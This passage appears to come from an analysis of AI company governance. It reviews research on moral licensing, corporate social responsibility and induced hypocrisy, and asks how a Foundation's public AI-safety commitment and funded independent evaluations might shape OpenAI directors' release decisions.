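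The evidence for moral licensing in general has weakened. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (2015), by Irene Blanken, Niels van de Ven and Marcel Zeelenberg, combined 91 studies and found a fairly small average effect of 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, a common sign that journals have passed over studies that found no effect. Blanken and colleagues had already tried three times to repeat a well-known experiment in which people who wrote about their own good qualities gave less to charity. None of the attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, reproduced the result. *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?* (2019), by Niclas Kuper and Antonia Bott, corrected the combined estimate for missing studies. One method gave 0.18 and another roughly zero.

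There is a little evidence about company leaders. Margaret Ormiston and Elaine Wong studied 49 large American companies in *License to Ill* (2013). Those that had done more for social causes later behaved worse towards the people their business affected, especially where the chief executive cared a lot about looking moral. However, *Corporate Social Responsibility for Irresponsibility* (2012), by Matthew Kotchen and Jon Moon, covered nearly 3,000 companies over fifteen years and found that they tended to do more good after they had done harm, presumably to make up for it. With only 49 companies, Ormiston and Wong could not easily rule out that giving and misconduct went together for a reason like this.

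If moral licensing affects OpenAI's directors, the effect is probably small. It would also differ from the pressure in the five-step argument, because a director who feels licensed isn't worried about losing grants and would be just as careless if the Foundation had already sold its shares and put the money in government bonds.

### A promise that favours caution

The $25 billion is partly for AI resilience, and a public promise to make AI safer could pull directors towards delay. *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), by Elizabeth Mullen and Benoît Monin, reviews psychologists' findings that good behaviour sometimes leads to more of it and sometimes to less. People seem more likely to act consistently with a good act when they see it as an expression of their values, and may feel free to relax when they see it as progress towards a goal.

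Publicly urging others to do something may change people's own behaviour more when they are also reminded of their failures to do it. *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms* (1994), by Jeff Stone and colleagues, describes an experiment with 72 students. Some recorded a speech urging others to use condoms, and some of those speakers also recalled times when they had failed to do so themselves. Afterwards, 83% of the students who had done both bought condoms, against 33% of those who had only made the speech. With only eighteen people in each group, these percentages are imprecise, but making the speech clearly had little effect by itself.

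OpenAI's directors have made their public statement, and since July they have also had a serious failure to look back on. California's lawsuit will keep reminding them of it, and Christiano and Zico Kolter may do the same in committee. OpenAI's decision in September to hold back a release fits this account, though it has other explanations too.

The promise would bind directors more tightly if they had also committed to acting on the safety tests the Foundation funds. If the Foundation paid independent evaluators to examine OpenAI's own models and published their reports, a director who wanted to release a model the evaluators had doubts about would have to explain why the board had ignored findings it paid for.
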